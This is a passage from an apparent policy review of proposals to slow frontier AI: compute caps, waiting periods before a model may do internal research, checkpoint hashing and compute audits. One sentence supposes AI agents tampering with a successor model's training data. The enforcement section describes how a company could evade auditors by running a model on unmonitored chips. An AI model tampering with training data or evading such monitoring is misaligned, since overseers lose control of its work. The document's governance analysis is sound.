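The main alternative is to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI research rapidly accelerates itself, by a year. The paper also illustrates a milder shift, in which capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19% and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company would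 have more to sell while its research slowed.

A cap on the share of compute used for research weakens as the company buys more chips. In ronbodkin's model, as in the one it adapts, compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 17 months. A lag doesn't weaken this way, because the wait applies to a new model no matter how many chips the company owns.

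In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), Lifland and a co-author, posting as elifland and romeo, judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the lag for its longer-term benefits. They think the choice is close enough that if one is much more feasible, it should be preferred.

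Developers may be able to reduce the danger almost as much without slowing research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among safety research, customers and capabilities research. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

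Gan's result depends on whether safety research can use the extra compute well and on the limits the regulator sets. It doesn't cover a lag of several years. But it suggests that people who use a waiting period to make AI safer may need more compute as well as time.

### Starting the clock with a fingerprint

A law also has to define when a model is finished, which is difficult because developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training and often improve a model after they start using it. The most detailed answer is in a LessWrong post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes that the waiting period start when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor.

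A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Changing any weight changes the hash, so an auditor can later check whether the model in use is the one whose hash the developer filed. The developer doesn't have to hand over the model itself.

After filing, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because a short test is more likely to miss some faults, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a task is very long. This rule is stricter than Amodei's proposal, which would let staff use a new model immediately for anything except improving later models.

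The developer could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang decided against also pausing training, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also accumulate better methods during the pause and could make a larger jump when it ended.

A developer could therefore file a checkpoint every week and, after the first wait, start using a new version every week. The testers would also have a new version to examine every week, and they might not keep up unless they could focus on what had changed.

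The proposal includes an emergency exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, the auditor may let the developer use that one checkpoint early, only to respond to the incident. A public body must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. The exception is far narrower than an emergency authorization for a medicine, and it wouldn't cover a developer that merely feared falling behind a competitor.

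### A wait spent in public use

The wait could include public use as well as testing inside the company. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's wait but would require the developer to release the model first. No model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, proposes a simpler rule, under which developers could use only publicly released models in their own research.

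Patel argues that the problems a developer must solve before the public can safely use a model are among those it must solve before the model can safely build its successor. If a company's monitoring can't reliably catch a customer who wants help with a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data.

Millions of users would find faults that a small team would miss, but release also exposes the public to those faults and gives competitors a stronger model. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research, which would keep foreign competitors from using them to catch up during the wait. That would work only if the refusals were hard to get around, and Patel, in arguing for the rule, assumes that a developer's safeguards may be weak.

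### Too short to matter?

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The trial would then delay loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls those assumptions optimistic. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which counts research during the wait, is less than half as long.

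Even a 60-day wait would gain less time than Amodei wanted. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day added to the wait between 14 and 60 days adds about two days of delay. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months.

Amodei presents the 14 days as a "first small step" and would let an agency lengthen the legal wait. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. On that view, a delay of a few months helps mainly if governments use it to arrange something stronger.

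### Smaller firms and China

A new legal duty is usually harder for a small company to meet, because it has fewer staff to keep records and deal with auditors. Delaying a release would be especially costly, because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors match the model. A wait that covers only research use doesn't stop sales, so it threatens a small developer's income much less.

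Lawmakers can also exempt most companies. annawang would set a minimum capability below which no wait applies, and SB 53 requires pre-release reports only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An exemption based on revenue alone would miss a small company with a very capable model. An exemption for models that don't advance the whole industry's frontier, as in Anthropic's trial, would never delay companies that are catching up. That would help small firms, but it would reduce the leader's advantage and might make the leader less willing to wait.

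American developers that wait could also lose ground to Chinese ones that don't. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, which matters more as AI takes over research. Parrack considers ways the argument could fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls breaking down.

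Slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills on chips and export controls.

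These replies are fairly convincing if a wait sets developers back two to five months, but much less so for the slowdown of several years that Lifland thinks necessary. Lifland agrees that the American lead is nowhere near that long, and concludes that such a slowdown probably needs international coordination.

### Which models must wait, and who would know

Under Amodei's wording, the models that have to wait would be those with "significantly greater capabilities", but there is no agreed way to measure that. If the law compared each model only with the one before, a developer could avoid the wait by improving in small steps. Ten gains of 9% each, for example, would more than double a test score without any single gain reaching a 10% threshold. A badly worded change control plan leaves the same gap for medical software.

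annawang's design closes this gap by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the small gains add up. If a developer says a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, it pays a penalty. The comparison still depends on tests that capture what matters, and a developer would have reason to choose tests on which its new model did poorly.

"Enhance" is also hard to define. A new model that helps staff write safety tests, fix software or clean data may also make the next model more capable. Banning all internal use would avoid disputes over what counts as enhancement, but it would also prevent the model from doing useful work. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the main problem with slowing AI is that nobody knows how to do it in practice, which lets both supporters and opponents argue about policies that don't exist. Amodei's wait is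 more definite than most such ideas, but a bill would still have to define these terms.

Enforcing a waiting period also requires checking that the developer isn't secretly using the model. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a simple delay on internal use requires auditors to account for a company's compute, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. A hash proves which model the developer filed, but not whether a copy is running elsewhere.

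Under the proposed remedy, companies would log every job their chips run, and outside auditors would verify the totals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the compute cap's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method is not robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

An error of that size would matter less for a cap than for a waiting period. If it means that 6% of a company's compute could escape notice, a 15% cap could become 21% in practice, still far below the 64% in their example. Under a waiting period, the company could use that 6% to have the new model do research from the day it was trained. A large developer has enough chips for that to be a serious breach, so auditors would need other evidence, such as records of who can access the model's weights and interviews with the staff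 working on the next model.
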